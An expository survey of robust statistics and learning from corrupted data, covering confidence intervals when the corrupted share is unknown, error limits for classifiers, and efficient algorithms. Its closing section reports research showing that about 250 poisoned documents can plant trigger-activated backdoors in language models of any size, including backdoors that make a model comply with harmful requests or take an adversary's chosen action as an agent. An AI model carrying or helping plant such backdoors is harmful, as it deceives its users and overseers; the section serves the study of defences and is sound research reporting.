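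Karakulev and colleagues repeated the regression, classification and PCA simulations of Osama and colleagues and found that their own method had lower average errors than robust risk minimization, Huber's loss and Sever. The other three methods used bounds between two and six times the true corrupted share, so part of the advantage may come from not having to use a loose bound.

The method is most attractive when the share keeps changing. In a test on smartphone sensor data arriving in batches of 100, the researchers flipped between 0 and 30% of the positive labels in each batch, most often about 10%. The new method detected more of the true positives than robust risk minimization, which used a fixed bound of 30% that was too high for most batches.

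Neural networks need an extra step, because the weights on the examples become equal once a network has memorized every label. The method gives zero weight to the examples least likely to be clean once accuracy on held-out data starts to fall. The held-out data can contain wrong labels too. On CIFAR-10 with 45% of labels switched to one particular wrong class, this version reached 89.1% accuracy, compared with 52.3% for standard training and 72.5% for the best competing method that used the true share. It reached 77.0% with another class-dependent pattern of errors at the same rate, compared with 75.0% for standard training. On Food101 the method did best without the extra step, so users still have to decide whether to include it.

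In covariance estimation, the method can fail completely. The model can make the density arbitrarily high by fitting an extremely narrow distribution to a few points and treating all the others as corrupted. To prevent this, Karakulev and colleagues required the estimated number of clean examples to be at least 35 out of 50, which is the same as supplying an upper bound of 30% on the corrupted share.

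## Error bars when the corrupted share is unknown

An adaptive method can be almost as accurate as one that uses ε, but its user doesn't know how accurate the estimate is. The median shows why. Computing it takes no bound at all, yet its error depends on ε. For n readings from a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation 1, under mixture contamination, Luo and Gao give the guarantee

|median − θ| ≤ 2.57(1.36/√n + ε),

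which holds in at least 95% of samples when 1/√n and ε are small. With 10,000 readings, the right-hand side is 0.035 if the data are clean and 0.163 if ε is 5%. Since ε can't be read off the data, the user can't tell which figure applies.

A 95% confidence interval is a range, computed from the data, that contains the true value in at least 95% of samples. If we know the corrupted share ε, we can take the median plus or minus a bound on its error that depends on ε. If we know only an upper bound ε̃, we can use ε̃ in place of ε. The resulting interval is still valid, but with a bound of 5% it stays at least 0.26 long, even with unlimited clean data. Ideally, an interval would be valid for every ε up to 5% and still become short when the data are clean.

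### The price for a normal mean

Luo and Gao proved that this is possible only to a very limited extent. If ε is known, the shortest valid interval has length of order

1/√n + ε.

If the user knows only that ε is at most 5%, the order becomes

1/√(ln n) + 1/√(ln(1/ε)).

Ignoring constants, the first formula gives an interval length of 0.01 for 10,000 clean readings, and the second gives about 0.33. Halving the first length takes four times as many readings, while halving the second means going from n readings to n⁴, here from 10,000 to 10¹⁶, even if every reading is clean.

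The proof uses the interval to build a test. Suppose an interval is valid for every corrupted share up to 5%, and is usually shorter than r on clean data with mean 0. On such data, it usually contains 0 and is too short to also contain r. If the mean is r and 5% of the data are corrupted, it usually contains r. Checking whether the interval contains r would therefore distinguish the two situations, so no such interval exists if no test can distinguish them.

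An adversary can make them very hard to distinguish. Let φ be the standard normal density, and let the bad readings have density

20φ(x) − 19φ(x − r).

Mixing 5% of these with 95% of readings centred on r gives exactly φ(x), the clean distribution with mean 0. The adversary can't use this formula unchanged, because it is negative for x above roughly 0.051/r and a density can't be negative. Luo and Gao therefore adjust it in the far tail, where readings are rare. If r is 0.01, the formula turns negative at about 5.1, and a million clean readings have a 13% chance of including one that large. A valid interval must then usually be at least 0.01 long, whereas the classical interval for a million clean readings has length 0.004.

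The largest of n normal readings is typically about √(2 ln n), so the adversary can hide a shift of order 0.051/√(2 ln n), which explains the 1/√(ln n) term. The formula omits constants, including the 0.051 that comes from the 5% bound, so 0.33 is larger than the unavoidable length at this sample size.

### Combining quantiles at many levels

Luo and Gao's interval relies on the adversary not choosing which clean readings disappear under mixture contamination. For a number t, q is the chance that a standard normal reading exceeds t. We take the reading a share 2q of the way up the sorted list and add t. For example, when t is 2, q is 2.3%, so we add 2 to the reading 4.6% of the way up. On clean data, the result is about θ + 0.31.

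An adversary with 5% of the data can raise this figure only to about θ + 0.33, by making all the bad readings very high. In general, with high probability, the figure exceeds θ by at most 2/t, so subtracting 2/t gives a valid lower limit for θ without using ε. Very low bad readings can push this limit far down, which lengthens the interval but leaves it valid. If ε is less than q, however, they can't push the figure below θ before the subtraction, apart from sampling error.

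Luo and Gao compute this lower limit for every t from 1.6 up to a maximum that depends on n, and keep the highest. They find the upper limit symmetrically. Choosing the tightest limits is safe because all the limits are valid at once with 95% probability. A larger t reduces the allowance 2/t but tolerates fewer bad readings, so the t that determines the interval's length adjusts to ε automatically.

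The adaptive interval's length has the best possible order, but its constants are large. On 10,000 typical clean readings, its length is about 1.2, compared with 0.33 for the median interval with a bound of 5%. The adaptive interval would be shorter only with more than 10⁴⁰ readings. At ordinary sample sizes, the median interval is the better choice for someone who trusts the 5% bound.

*Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea in every direction for a mean vector with d entries. The resulting region has a diameter of order 1/√(ln(n/d)) + 1/√(ln(1/ε)), but computing it takes time exponential in d. The paper also proves that algorithms that access the data only through averages need either exponentially many queries or about d^m examples, up to a constant in the exponent, to reach a diameter of order 1/√m. Halving the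 diameter multiplies m by four, so with 10 entries, going from m = 2 to m = 8 raises d^m from 100 to 100 million. This barrier doesn't apply to estimating the mean itself, or to building the region when ε is known.

### When the interval never shrinks

The normal distribution is a fairly favourable case because its tails are thin. The Laplace distribution has density e^(−|x|)/2, and shifting it by r multiplies the density by at most e^r at any point. The adversary's formula is a valid density whenever e^r is at most 20/19, which allows r up to 0.051. The imitation is exact, so with a bound of 5% no amount of clean data can make a valid interval shorter than 0.051. When ε is known, the shortest valid intervals for the Laplace and normal distributions have lengths of the same order.

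An unknown standard deviation σ has the same effect on normal data. If 95% of readings have mean 0.04 and standard deviation 0.99, an adversary can choose the other 5% so that the mixture is exactly a standard normal distribution, with mean 0. Luo and Gao proved that the error bar's length must stay proportional to σ even if the user knows σ to within a factor of two. If the user knows the corrupted share ε, not knowing σ changes the length by at most a constant factor.

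Their result also depends on mixture contamination. If the adversary can remove chosen parts of the clean distribution as well as add to it, 5% contamination is enough to turn a normal distribution with mean 0 into one with mean 0.125. No interval can then be shorter than 0.125.

For yes-or-no data, the problem is the same as with the fake reviews in the first section. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (Cho, Luo and Gao, 2025) gives the example of a sample with 10% ones. The true proportion may be 0.1 with no corruption, or 0 with 10% corruption, so an interval valid in both cases must be at least 0.1 long. The length needed also depends on where the proportion lies. If 1,000 readings are all zeros and ε is below one half, an interval from 0 to about 0.015 is valid.

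Grouping can help. Suppose each reading counts the faulty parts in a batch of m, and a bad reading spoils a whole batch. For a fault rate well away from 0 and 1, the shortest interval has length of order

(1/√m)[1/√(ln n) + 1/√(ln(1/ε))] + 1/m.

Large batches produce nearly normal counts, and the length shrinks as the batches grow.

Cho and colleagues also studied the random network that Jain and colleagues used, in which some nodes have arbitrary links. One can estimate the link probability without knowing ε, but the best confidence interval for it doesn't get shorter as ε approaches zero. A shorter interval could be used to detect hidden communities in networks where detection is known to be impossible.

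### Bad readings with ordinary noise

Adapting to an unknown corrupted share widens the error bars less if the adversary can't control the measurement noise. Bradley Efron's two-groups model is the mean-shift contamination of the previous section, in which bad readings have the wrong centre but ordinary noise. It suits a laboratory where a few cells of the wrong type get into a batch but the instrument measures every cell properly.

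Wang, Chai and Gao (2026) found in *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* that, on clean data, the confidence interval's length is of order n^(−1/4) when the standard deviation σ is known but the corrupted share ε is not. At that rate, halving the length takes 16 times as many readings. Ignoring constant factors, the length for 10,000 readings is 0.1, compared with 0.01 when ε is known and 0.33 when bad readings may be arbitrary.

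An example shows where n^(−1/4) comes from. Suppose σ is 1 and at most 40% of readings are corrupted. Either all readings have centre 0.08, or 60% have centre 0 and the corrupted 40% have centre 0.2. The overall mean is 0.08 in both cases, and the variance is 1 in the first and 1.0096 in the second. But 10,000 readings determine the variance only to within about 0.014, so a valid interval must usually include both 0 and 0.08. In general, a hidden shift of r changes the variance by an amount of order r². The sample can detect only changes of order 1/√n or larger, so a shift of order n^(−1/4) can go undetected.

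If σ is unknown too, a slightly different σ can explain the change in variance. The interval's length is then of order n^(−1/8), or 0.32 for 10,000 clean readings, when the bound on the corrupted share is at most one third. The user must also decide in advance whether to assume that the bad readings have ordinary noise, because Wang and colleagues proved that an interval valid against arbitrary bad readings can't reach the shorter length even when that assumption is true.

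Missing readings raise a similar problem, although we can count them. In *Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data*, Ma, Verchand and colleagues (2026) consider normal data with a known σ. If a fixed share of readings is missing purely at random and the user knows this, the confidence interval has length of order 1/√n. If the user doesn't know this, the length is of order 1/√(ln n), because whatever caused the gaps might have depended on the missing values. If no readings are missing, the user can see this, and the length is again of order 1/√n.

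### Why regression can escape the cost

In linear regression, Xie and colleagues construct an interval for one coefficient whose length is of order 1/√(n(1 − ε)²), whether or not the user knows the corrupted share ε. Ignoring constants, the length for 10,000 examples is 0.01 when the data are clean and 0.05 when 80% of the responses are corrupted. The features must be intact, and the errors in the responses must be independent of them.

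With one feature that is symmetric around zero, the ratio of response to feature is, as before, equally likely to fall above or below the true slope. The number of ratios below the slope therefore follows the same distribution as the number of heads in fair coin tosses. With 10,000 examples, it lies between 4,900 and 5,100 about 95% of the time, so the 4,900th and 5,100th smallest ratios are the limits of a roughly 95% confidence interval for the slope. Corruption spreads the ratios out, which widens the interval by the right amount without requiring an estimate of ε.

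With several features, Xie and colleagues first remove from the chosen feature and the response the part that the other features explain. They then keep every slope at which the remaining errors look unrelated to the chosen feature. The cut-off for this check doesn't depend on ε. The proof requires n to be large compared with p², where p is the number of features, and even more data when ε is close to 1.

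In simulations with 20 features and up to 80% corruption, the new method's intervals contained the true coefficient at least 95% of the time. A residual bootstrap, which refits the model to resampled errors, also gave short intervals, but they tended to miss the true value too often and took 25 to 180 times as long to compute. On the Boston Housing data, ordinary least squares found 8 of 11 coefficients significant at the 5% level, and the new method found 6. After the researchers corrupted about a tenth of the responses, the new method found 4. Its intervals can still be too wide to be useful, even though their length is of the best possible order.

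Both conditions are essential. If features may also be wrong, clean data with a slope of 0 can look identical to data with a slope of 0.01, slightly less noise and one third corruption. If only responses are wrong but the errors depend on the features, 40% corruption can make a slope of 0.07 look like 0. An interval that covers both possible slopes must therefore be at least 0.01 long in the first case and 0.07 in the second.

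In all these problems, the length of the error bar depends on how large a change in the answer the permitted corruption could hide. The table gives the order of this length when the data are clean but the user knows only a fixed upper bound on the corrupted share. If the user knew the data were clean, every row would be 1/√n.

| Problem | Order of length on clean data | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
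| Normal mean, arbitrary bad readings, σ known | 1/√(ln n) | 0.33 |
| Normal mean, arbitrary bad readings, σ unknown | constant | does not shrink |
| Laplace mean, arbitrary bad readings | constant | does not shrink |
| Normal mean, bad readings with ordinary noise, σ known | n^(−1/4) | 0.1 |
| Normal mean, bad readings with ordinary noise, σ unknown | n^(−1/8) | 0.32 |
| Regression coefficient, intact features, independent errors | 1/√n | 0.01 |

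### What a small trusted bound buys

The median is the same number whatever bound the user supplies, but its margin of error is not. The guarantee at the start of this section gives these margins for normal data with σ = 1:

| Bound ε̃ | 10,000 readings | 1,000,000 readings |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | ±0.163 | ±0.132 |
| 1% | ±0.061 | ±0.029 |
| 0.1% | ±0.038 | ±0.006 |

With a bound of 5% on the corrupted share, collecting a hundred times as much data shortens the interval by only a fifth. Lowering the bound to 1% shortens it far more, and an audit that finds no bad readings among 300 is enough to support that bound. Supporting a bound of 0.1% would take an audit that finds none among 3,000.

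A cleverer interval can't replace a smaller bound. Luo and Gao worked out how the shortest possible length depends on ε̃, for bounds up to 5%. On clean data it is of order

1/√n + ε̃/√(ln(nε̃² + e)).

The median interval has length of order 1/√n + ε̃, so adapting to ε reduces the second term only by a factor of the square root of a logarithm. This factor is 2.8 for a million readings and a bound of 5%. If ε̃ is at most 1/√n, which is 1% for 10,000 readings, not knowing ε does not change the order of the interval's length. The median interval also works when σ is unknown, if a robust estimate replaces σ.

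The interval is reliable only if the bound is valid. Suppose the actual corrupted share ε is 5%, which lets an adversary shift the median by 0.066. A user with a million readings and an assumed bound of 1% would report a margin of 0.029, so under this attack the interval would almost always miss the true mean.

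## The smallest error any classifier can guarantee

In two-class classification, an adversary can force some error however much data we collect. The amount depends on what the adversary may change and on whether the classifier must always give the same answer for the same input. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, and clean labels always follow a target function from a known set of candidates. The limits below omit the excess error τ, the small extra error that more data can remove.

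### Why the error can be twice the corrupted share

Suppose an adversary overwrites 100 of 1,000 examples. The target function disagrees with at most those 100, so ERM finds a candidate that makes at most 100 mistakes on the corrupted data. Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* that all of these mistakes may fall on examples the adversary left alone. The candidate may also be wrong about the 100 clean examples the adversary overwrote. It would then misclassify 200 of the original 1,000, an error of 2ε.

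Under malicious noise, where the clean examples removed are chosen at random, ERM's candidate makes at most 100 mistakes on the 900 clean examples, so its error is at most ε/(1 − ε), or 11.1%. If the adversary changes only labels, the limit is 2ε again, because 100 labels in the data differ from the target's and ERM's candidate may differ from the data on 100 others.

No deterministic classifier, meaning one that always gives the same answer for the same input, can guarantee an error below 2ε. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz proved this for replacement contamination. Suppose 20% of patients have identical features, and two candidate classifiers agree about everyone else, but one calls these patients healthy and the other calls them ill. The adversary flips each of these patients' labels with probability one half, which corrupts 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of the data on average. Each label in the group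 is then equally likely to be healthy or ill whichever candidate is the target, so even an unlimited sample can't reveal the target. A deterministic classifier must give the whole group the same label, so its error is 20% under one of the two targets. Because the adversary changed only labels, the 2ε limit also holds when the features are intact.

The argument for malicious noise is similar. Suppose the group makes up 100 of the 900 clean patients, and the adversary plants 100 more patients with the same features and the opposite label. The two labels are then equally common in the group, so a deterministic classifier may be wrong about every clean patient in it, or 11.1% of all clean patients.

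A randomized classifier gives each label a probability for each input and picks its answer at random using those probabilities. If it tosses a coin for every patient in the group, it mislabels about half of them under either target. Its overall error is 10% when the adversary changes labels and 5.6% under malicious noise.

The coin improves only the worst-case error. A deterministic classifier is wrong about either the whole group or nobody in it, so if the two targets are equally likely, its average error is the same as the coin's. But the probability is also useful in itself, because a doctor who sees "50%" learns that the data don't settle the diagnosis.

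### The limits for randomized classifiers

In 1999 Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that no randomized classifier can guarantee an error below half of ε/(1 − ε) under malicious noise. They could approach this limit only with more examples than there are possible inputs. With a sample proportional to the VC dimension, they reached an error of 6/7 of ε/(1 − ε), and asked whether a sample of that size could achieve one half. Blanc proved in April 2026 that it can, and found the limits for the other kinds of corruption.

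| Corruption | Deterministic limit | At ε = 0.1 | Randomized limit | At ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | ε/(1 − ε) | 0.111 | ½ · ε/(1 − ε) | 0.056 |
| Replacement, feature distribution unknown | 2ε | 0.20 | 1.5ε | 0.15 |
| Replacement, feature distribution known | 2ε | 0.20 | ε | 0.10 |
| Hostile label changes | 2ε | 0.20 | ε | 0.10 |

The limit of 1.5ε was surprising because the best upper and lower limits until then were 2ε and ε. An example shows where the extra 0.5ε comes from. Among 10,000 clean patients, 1,000 are of type A, 1,000 are of type B, and the other 8,000 belong to 800 rarer types, with about 10 of each. The adversary overwrites all the type B patients, turning 990 into type A patients with the wrong label and leaving 10 as type B patients, also with the wrong label.

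Type A now has about as many wrong labels as right ones, so the best a classifier can do is guess at random. It is then wrong about half of the type A patients, which adds 5 percentage points to the error. Type B looks just like the 800 rare types, each with about 10 consistent labels. A classifier that follows those labels is right about the rare types but wrong about every type B patient, which adds another 10 points. The total error is 15%.

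Someone who knew that type B makes up 10% of patients would notice that only 10 type B patients remain. Tossing a coin for type B as well would reduce the total error to 10%. Knowing how common each kind of input is can therefore lower the limit from 1.5ε to ε. When only labels can be wrong, the training data already show how common each kind is.

Randomness is essential only when some single input is common. If every input is rare, we can toss the coin once for each input and keep the result, and the lucky and unlucky choices nearly cancel out over the population. Klivans and colleagues do this by dividing the inputs into many small regions and fixing a randomly drawn rule for each. The method works for normally distributed features and for a large number of independent yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be yes or no. The resulting classifier is deterministic and still has an error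 of at most ε + τ.

### One condition for every candidate

Blanc describes a randomized classifier by a number h(x) between −1 and 1 for each input x. It predicts +1 with probability (1 + h(x))/2. For malicious noise, the classifier must satisfy this condition for every candidate c:

average over the data of [c(x)y(2 − h(x)y) − h(x)y] ≤ 0.

If c agrees with the label y, the bracket equals 2 − 2h(x)y, which is four times the chance that the classifier gets the label wrong. If c disagrees with the label, the terms containing h cancel and the bracket equals −2. The condition therefore requires the classifier's expected number of mistakes on the examples that c fits to be at most half the number of examples that c doesn't fit.

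The condition holds for every candidate, including the target, although nobody knows which candidate is the target. The target fits all 900 clean examples and can fail only on the 100 planted ones. The classifier therefore makes at most 50 expected mistakes on the clean examples, an expected error rate of at most 50/900, or about 5.6%.

The condition doesn't contain ε. If the adversary had planted only 10 examples, the same calculation would give at most 5 expected mistakes on the 990 clean ones. The guarantee therefore holds whatever the true corrupted share is, but, as with other adaptive methods, stating it as a number still requires an upper bound on that share.

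### Why such a classifier exists

We can treat the search for h as a game in which one player chooses the classifier and an opponent chooses the candidate that makes the left side of the condition largest. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, if both players may randomize, it makes no difference who commits first. We therefore only need to find a good classifier for each known distribution over the candidates.

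Let the candidates vote on an input x, weighted by that distribution, and let t be their average vote. The condition then holds on average if

2t/(1 + t) ≤ h(x) ≤ 2t/(1 − t).

For example, if 55% of the votes are for +1, then t is 0.1 and h(x) must lie between 0.18 and 0.22, so the classifier must predict +1 with a probability between 59% and 61%. Drawing one candidate and copying its answer gives 55%, which is too low, while always following the majority of all the votes gives 100%, which is too high. With probability 16/19, Blanc's solution draws seven candidates and follows their majority, and otherwise it copies a single candidate. This gives 59.9% here. A majority of five would not favor the leading label strongly enough when the votes are almost evenly split.

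The small number of votes also keeps the classifier simple enough to learn. A classifier that memorized how often each label occurs at each input could fit the training data well and still fail on new inputs. The VC dimension of majorities of seven candidates is within a constant factor of that of the original set, so a sample size proportional to the original dimension is enough.

Picking a single candidate at random can't reach the limit, whatever probabilities we use. Suppose a factory has ten machines, and each candidate marks exactly one as faulty. The data show all ten equally often, always labelled as sound. The adversary may have planted all of the faulty machine's records, a tenth of the total, so that machine may never occur in clean data. For at least one possible target, any random choice among these candidates has an error of 10% or more, well above the limit of 5.6%. A majority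 vote among different candidates can call every machine sound, which no single candidate does.

### Finding the classifier with ERM

Blanc's algorithm relies on an ERM oracle, a routine that finds the candidate with the fewest mistakes on any labelled dataset. It starts from a single candidate and repeats three steps:

1. Form the classifier from the current mix of candidates, using votes of seven as above.
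2. Find the candidate that violates the condition most.
3. Add that candidate to the mix and reduce the weight of the others.

Step 2 is weighted ERM. An example that the current classifier is sure to get wrong counts three times as much as one it is sure to get right. The algorithm stops after a number of rounds of order 1/τ.

Learning requires on the order of v/τ² examples, where v is the VC dimension of the candidates. With v = 10 and τ = 0.01, that is 100,000, ignoring constants. If the factor multiplying ε/(1 − ε) can be 0.51 instead of 0.5, only about v/τ examples are needed, or 1,000 in this case, ignoring constants and logarithms.

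The same classifier achieves the 1.5ε limit under replacement contamination. It makes at most 50 expected mistakes on the surviving clean examples, and at worst it misclassifies all 100 that the adversary removed. The total is at most 150 expected mistakes on the original 1,000 examples, compared with 200 for ERM.

For hostile label changes, Blanc uses a simpler condition, which requires the classifier to disagree with each candidate no more often than the observed labels do. The labels disagree with the target on a share of at most ε, so the classifier's error is at most ε. Researchers on algorithmic fairness had already studied an equivalent condition called multiaccuracy. If the candidates describe groups of people, multiaccuracy requires the average prediction for each group to be close to the group's average label.

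This guarantee requires majorities of more candidates, on the order of 1/τ², and the number of examples grows as v/τ⁴. It measures error against the clean target. Many papers on label noise measure error against the noisy labels, and by that measure ERM already achieves an error of about ε.

No single method can reach the limits for both malicious noise and label changes. Suppose one input accounts for 30% of the data, and two thirds of its labels are +1 and the rest −1. If the adversary may have planted 10% of the data, the negative labels may all be false, and the classifier must predict +1 at least 75% of the time to stay within the limit. If the adversary may instead have changed 20% of all labels, the positive labels may all be false, and the classifier must predict +1 at most 67% of the time. The user therefore has to decide what kind of corruption to expect, though they don't have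 to know how much of the data is corrupted. A user who can't decide can use the method for malicious noise, whose error is at most 1.5ε in all these cases.

### Estimating how much the adversary must have changed

To reach an error of ε under replacement contamination, Blanc compares the data with the known distribution of features. For each candidate, the comparison gives a minimum number of examples the adversary must have changed if that candidate is the target.

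Suppose a candidate disagrees with 6% of the labels. If it is the target, the adversary changed at least 6% of the examples. Suppose also that one kind of patient makes up 10% of the population but 14% of the data. Then at least 4% of the examples are planted. To combine the two kinds of evidence, take a set F of inputs and compute

(share of examples where c(x) ≠ y or x is in F) − (known probability of F).

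In a large clean sample labelled by c, this difference is close to zero. Overwriting one of n examples can raise it by at most 1/n. If F is the overrepresented kind of patient and the wrong labels all lie outside F, the difference is 20% − 10% = 10%, so the adversary must have changed at least 10% of the data. The largest such difference over a suitable family of sets is the candidate's certificate. (Blanc also allows sets that contain an input with some probability.)

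The target's certificate can't exceed ε, apart from sampling error. Blanc used the minimax theorem again to prove that some randomized classifier disagrees with each candidate on a share of inputs no larger than that candidate's certificate plus τ. This classifier's error against the target is therefore at most about ε.

A separate sample of clean examples, even without labels, is enough to replace full knowledge of the feature distribution. Such a sample is often practical to get. For example, a hospital usually has many more patient records than expert diagnoses. But the guarantee fails if the adversary can tamper with this sample too.

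### An efficient method

Blanc's proof shows that the classifier exists but gives no fast way to find it, even with an ERM oracle. Klivans and colleagues solved this in September 2026 by turning the search into a series of rounds:

1. Start with a mix that contains one candidate.
2. Form a classifier that draws about 64/τ² candidates from the mix and follows their majority.
3. For every candidate, define a score, which is the classifier's error against that candidate minus an estimate of the candidate's certificate based on the current mix.
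4. Use the oracle to find a candidate with high scores over the rounds so far, and add it to the mix.

After the last round, the final classifier picks a round at random for each prediction and uses the classifier from that round.

Blanc's analysis implies that the average score over the current mix is at most slightly above zero in every round. The updating rule comes from online optimization, the study of repeated decisions whose payoffs appear only afterwards. It ensures that no fixed candidate's average score over all rounds is much higher than that of the mixes. The true target is a fixed candidate, so its average score is also at most slightly above zero. The final classifier's error is therefore at most ε + τ, even though the algorithm never uses ε.

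The learner uses the clean unlabelled sample to measure the classifier's error against each candidate and how far the features have shifted. This sample must contain on the order of v/τ⁴ examples, up to a logarithmic factor, compared with v/τ² labelled ones.

The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but it takes (300/τ)⁴ rounds, each of which calls the oracle. With τ = 0.1, that is 81 trillion calls. The oracle may also be slow, since exact ERM is NP-hard even for halfspaces, classifiers that separate the two classes with a line, a plane or the equivalent in higher dimensions.

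For this reason, Klivans and colleagues also give a method without an oracle. It replaces the candidates with low-degree polynomials and improves their coefficients by gradient steps. In every round, if some polynomial takes large values much more often in the training data than in the clean unlabelled sample, the method also removes the examples responsible. Apart from a small initial loss, this filtering removes at least as many corrupted examples as clean ones. Sever filters data in a similar way, but it relies on an assumed limit on the variance instead of a comparison with a clean sample.

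The method works if a low-degree polynomial approximates each candidate well under the clean distribution, and if polynomials of the features don't take extreme values too often. Normally distributed features and independent yes-or-no features both meet the second condition. All earlier efficient methods had an error of at least 2ε, even for a single halfspace with normally distributed features.

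### Running times that remain large

The running time depends on the degree of the polynomials. The table gives its order for d features. The symbol Õ omits logarithmic factors. "Hypercube" means that the features are independent and equally likely to be yes or no.

| Candidates | Features | Running time for error ε + τ |
|---|---|---|
| One halfspace | normal or hypercube | d^Õ(1/τ²) |
| Intersections of k halfspaces | normal or hypercube | d^Õ(log k/τ²) |
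| Decision trees of size s | hypercube | d^O(log(s/τ)) |
| Functions that never fall when a feature rises | hypercube | d^Õ(√d/τ) |

For one halfspace with 20 features and τ = 0.1, the first formula gives 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is far more than any computer could run, even though the time is polynomial in d for any fixed τ. Decision trees take much less time because their exponent depends on τ only through a logarithm.

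A much faster algorithm for halfspaces is unlikely to exist. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025) note in *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* that, even when only labels are wrong, replacing 1/τ² in the exponent with a smaller power of 1/τ would give a faster algorithm for a notoriously hard problem. The problem is to find a hidden set of yes-or-no features when each label records whether the number of yeses in the set is odd, and some labels are wrong.

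Accepting a larger error makes fast algorithms possible. If the features are normally distributed and only the labels are wrong, a 2015 algorithm by Amit Daniely runs in polynomial time, and its error on the noisy labels is at most the best halfspace's error times any chosen factor above 1. Methods of this kind rely on continuous features, and for two decades nobody had a comparable result for the hypercube.

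Chandrasekaran and colleagues gave the first algorithm for halfspaces over the hypercube whose running time is polynomial in both d and 1/τ. It tolerates wrong features as well as wrong labels. It first finds the features with the most influence on the label. If the halfspace depends almost entirely on those few features, linear programming finds it from a small sample. Otherwise, the many remaining features have small weights of similar size and their sum behaves roughly like Gaussian noise, so the algorithm can learn the large weights first and then the small ones.

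Parts of the method use fewer than 1/ε examples, so that the sample probably contains no corrupted ones. This works only when ε is tiny, and the guarantee is correspondingly weak. For label errors, the error is of order ε^(1/25), ignoring constants. At ε = 10%, this is 0.91, which is worse than tossing a coin. An error of 0.1 would require ε to be 10⁻²⁵. The researchers think the exponent can be improved. For now, the result shows that polynomial time is possible but doesn't give a usable method.

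### Added examples with correct labels

An adversary can do some harm even without false labels. In *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026) study an adversary who looks at n clean examples and then adds others. The added inputs may be very unusual, but their labels all match the target function. This setting matters for data curation, where a team examines the data it has before choosing what to add.

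ERM is safe against this adversary. The target fits every example, so ERM's choice fits them all too, including the n clean ones. With high probability, every candidate that fits n clean random examples has a small error. ERM's expected error therefore stays at order v ln(n/v)/n, however many examples the adversary adds.

On clean data, more sophisticated methods reduce the error to order v/n. Ignoring constants, this is 1% when n = 1,000 and v = 10, compared with 4.6% for ERM. Several of these methods train classifiers on different subsets of the data and take a majority vote. Larsen and colleagues prove that if each subset has at least m examples, an adversary who adds 2n/m examples can raise the error to the same order as ERM's. If each subset contains 500 of the 1,000 examples, four added examples are enough.

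The one-inclusion graph algorithm can do much worse. It predicts the label of a new case by considering that case together with the training examples, and its guarantee rests on a leave-one-out argument. If every member of this group is equally likely to be the one with the missing label, a method that is rarely wrong on average over the group is also rarely wrong about the new case. But the adversary chose the added examples after seeing the training data and before the new case arrived, so the new case is no longer a typical member. Larsen and colleagues construct a problem with a VC dimension of 1 in which adding n examples to n clean ones raises the expected error to 25%, however large n is.

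If the adversary must choose the added examples without seeing the clean ones, the one-inclusion graph algorithm still has an error of order v/n. The harm therefore comes from the dependence between the added and the clean examples.

Nobody knows whether some other method can achieve v/n against an adversary who sees the data. In every counterexample that Larsen and colleagues construct, a simple majority vote of all the candidates makes no mistakes, so the counterexamples don't rule out such a method. For two labels, such an adversary can increase ERM's error by at most the logarithmic factor. The question matters more with many classes, because ERM can then fail even on clean data. The one-inclusion graph algorithm is the only known method for some of those problems, and nobody has shown that its error still shrinks when someone adds correctly labelled examples.

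## When a few planted examples are enough

Experiments with language models suggest that when an adversary only wants a model to misbehave on inputs that contain a secret trigger, the number of planted examples matters far more than their share of the training data. An adversary who controls a millionth of the data may therefore still do harm, even though every limit in the previous section shrinks as the corrupted share ε shrinks.

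### The same 250 documents at every size

Security researchers call such a hidden behaviour a backdoor, and they call the planted examples poisoned. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each model from scratch on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the larger models were trained on far more clean text. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens, and each contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained three models per setting, 72 in total.

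The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens to choose from at each step, so it is low for fluent text and high for gibberish. They counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the poisoned share had determined success, the attack on the largest model would have needed more than 5,000 documents.

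Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, gave similar results. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for the backdoor to work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The same held for a backdoor that made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The required number did grow slightly with dataset size, roughly as the logarithm of its logarithm.

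The number of planted examples needed varies with the model, the behaviour and settings such as the learning rate. Backdoors also do not always last. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor in another model, and fine-tuning that directly taught the correct behaviour almost removed it. Souly and colleagues had not tested whether a backdoor from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, could survive the full process that turns a model into an assistant.

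### What experiments in 2026 added

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that it can. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, then trained the models on clean data to carry out tasks on a computer. Afterwards, with the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the 600-million-parameter model took the adversary's chosen action at least once in 32 attempts on 13% of test prompts, and the 4-billion-parameter model did so on 93%. All the models read the same 100 billion tokens, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the number of planted examples from the effect of their share. But the largest model still misbehaved sometimes when the share was only 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

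In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately in 161 fine-tuning runs. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. The number of poisoned examples mattered here too, but the number needed was well above 250.

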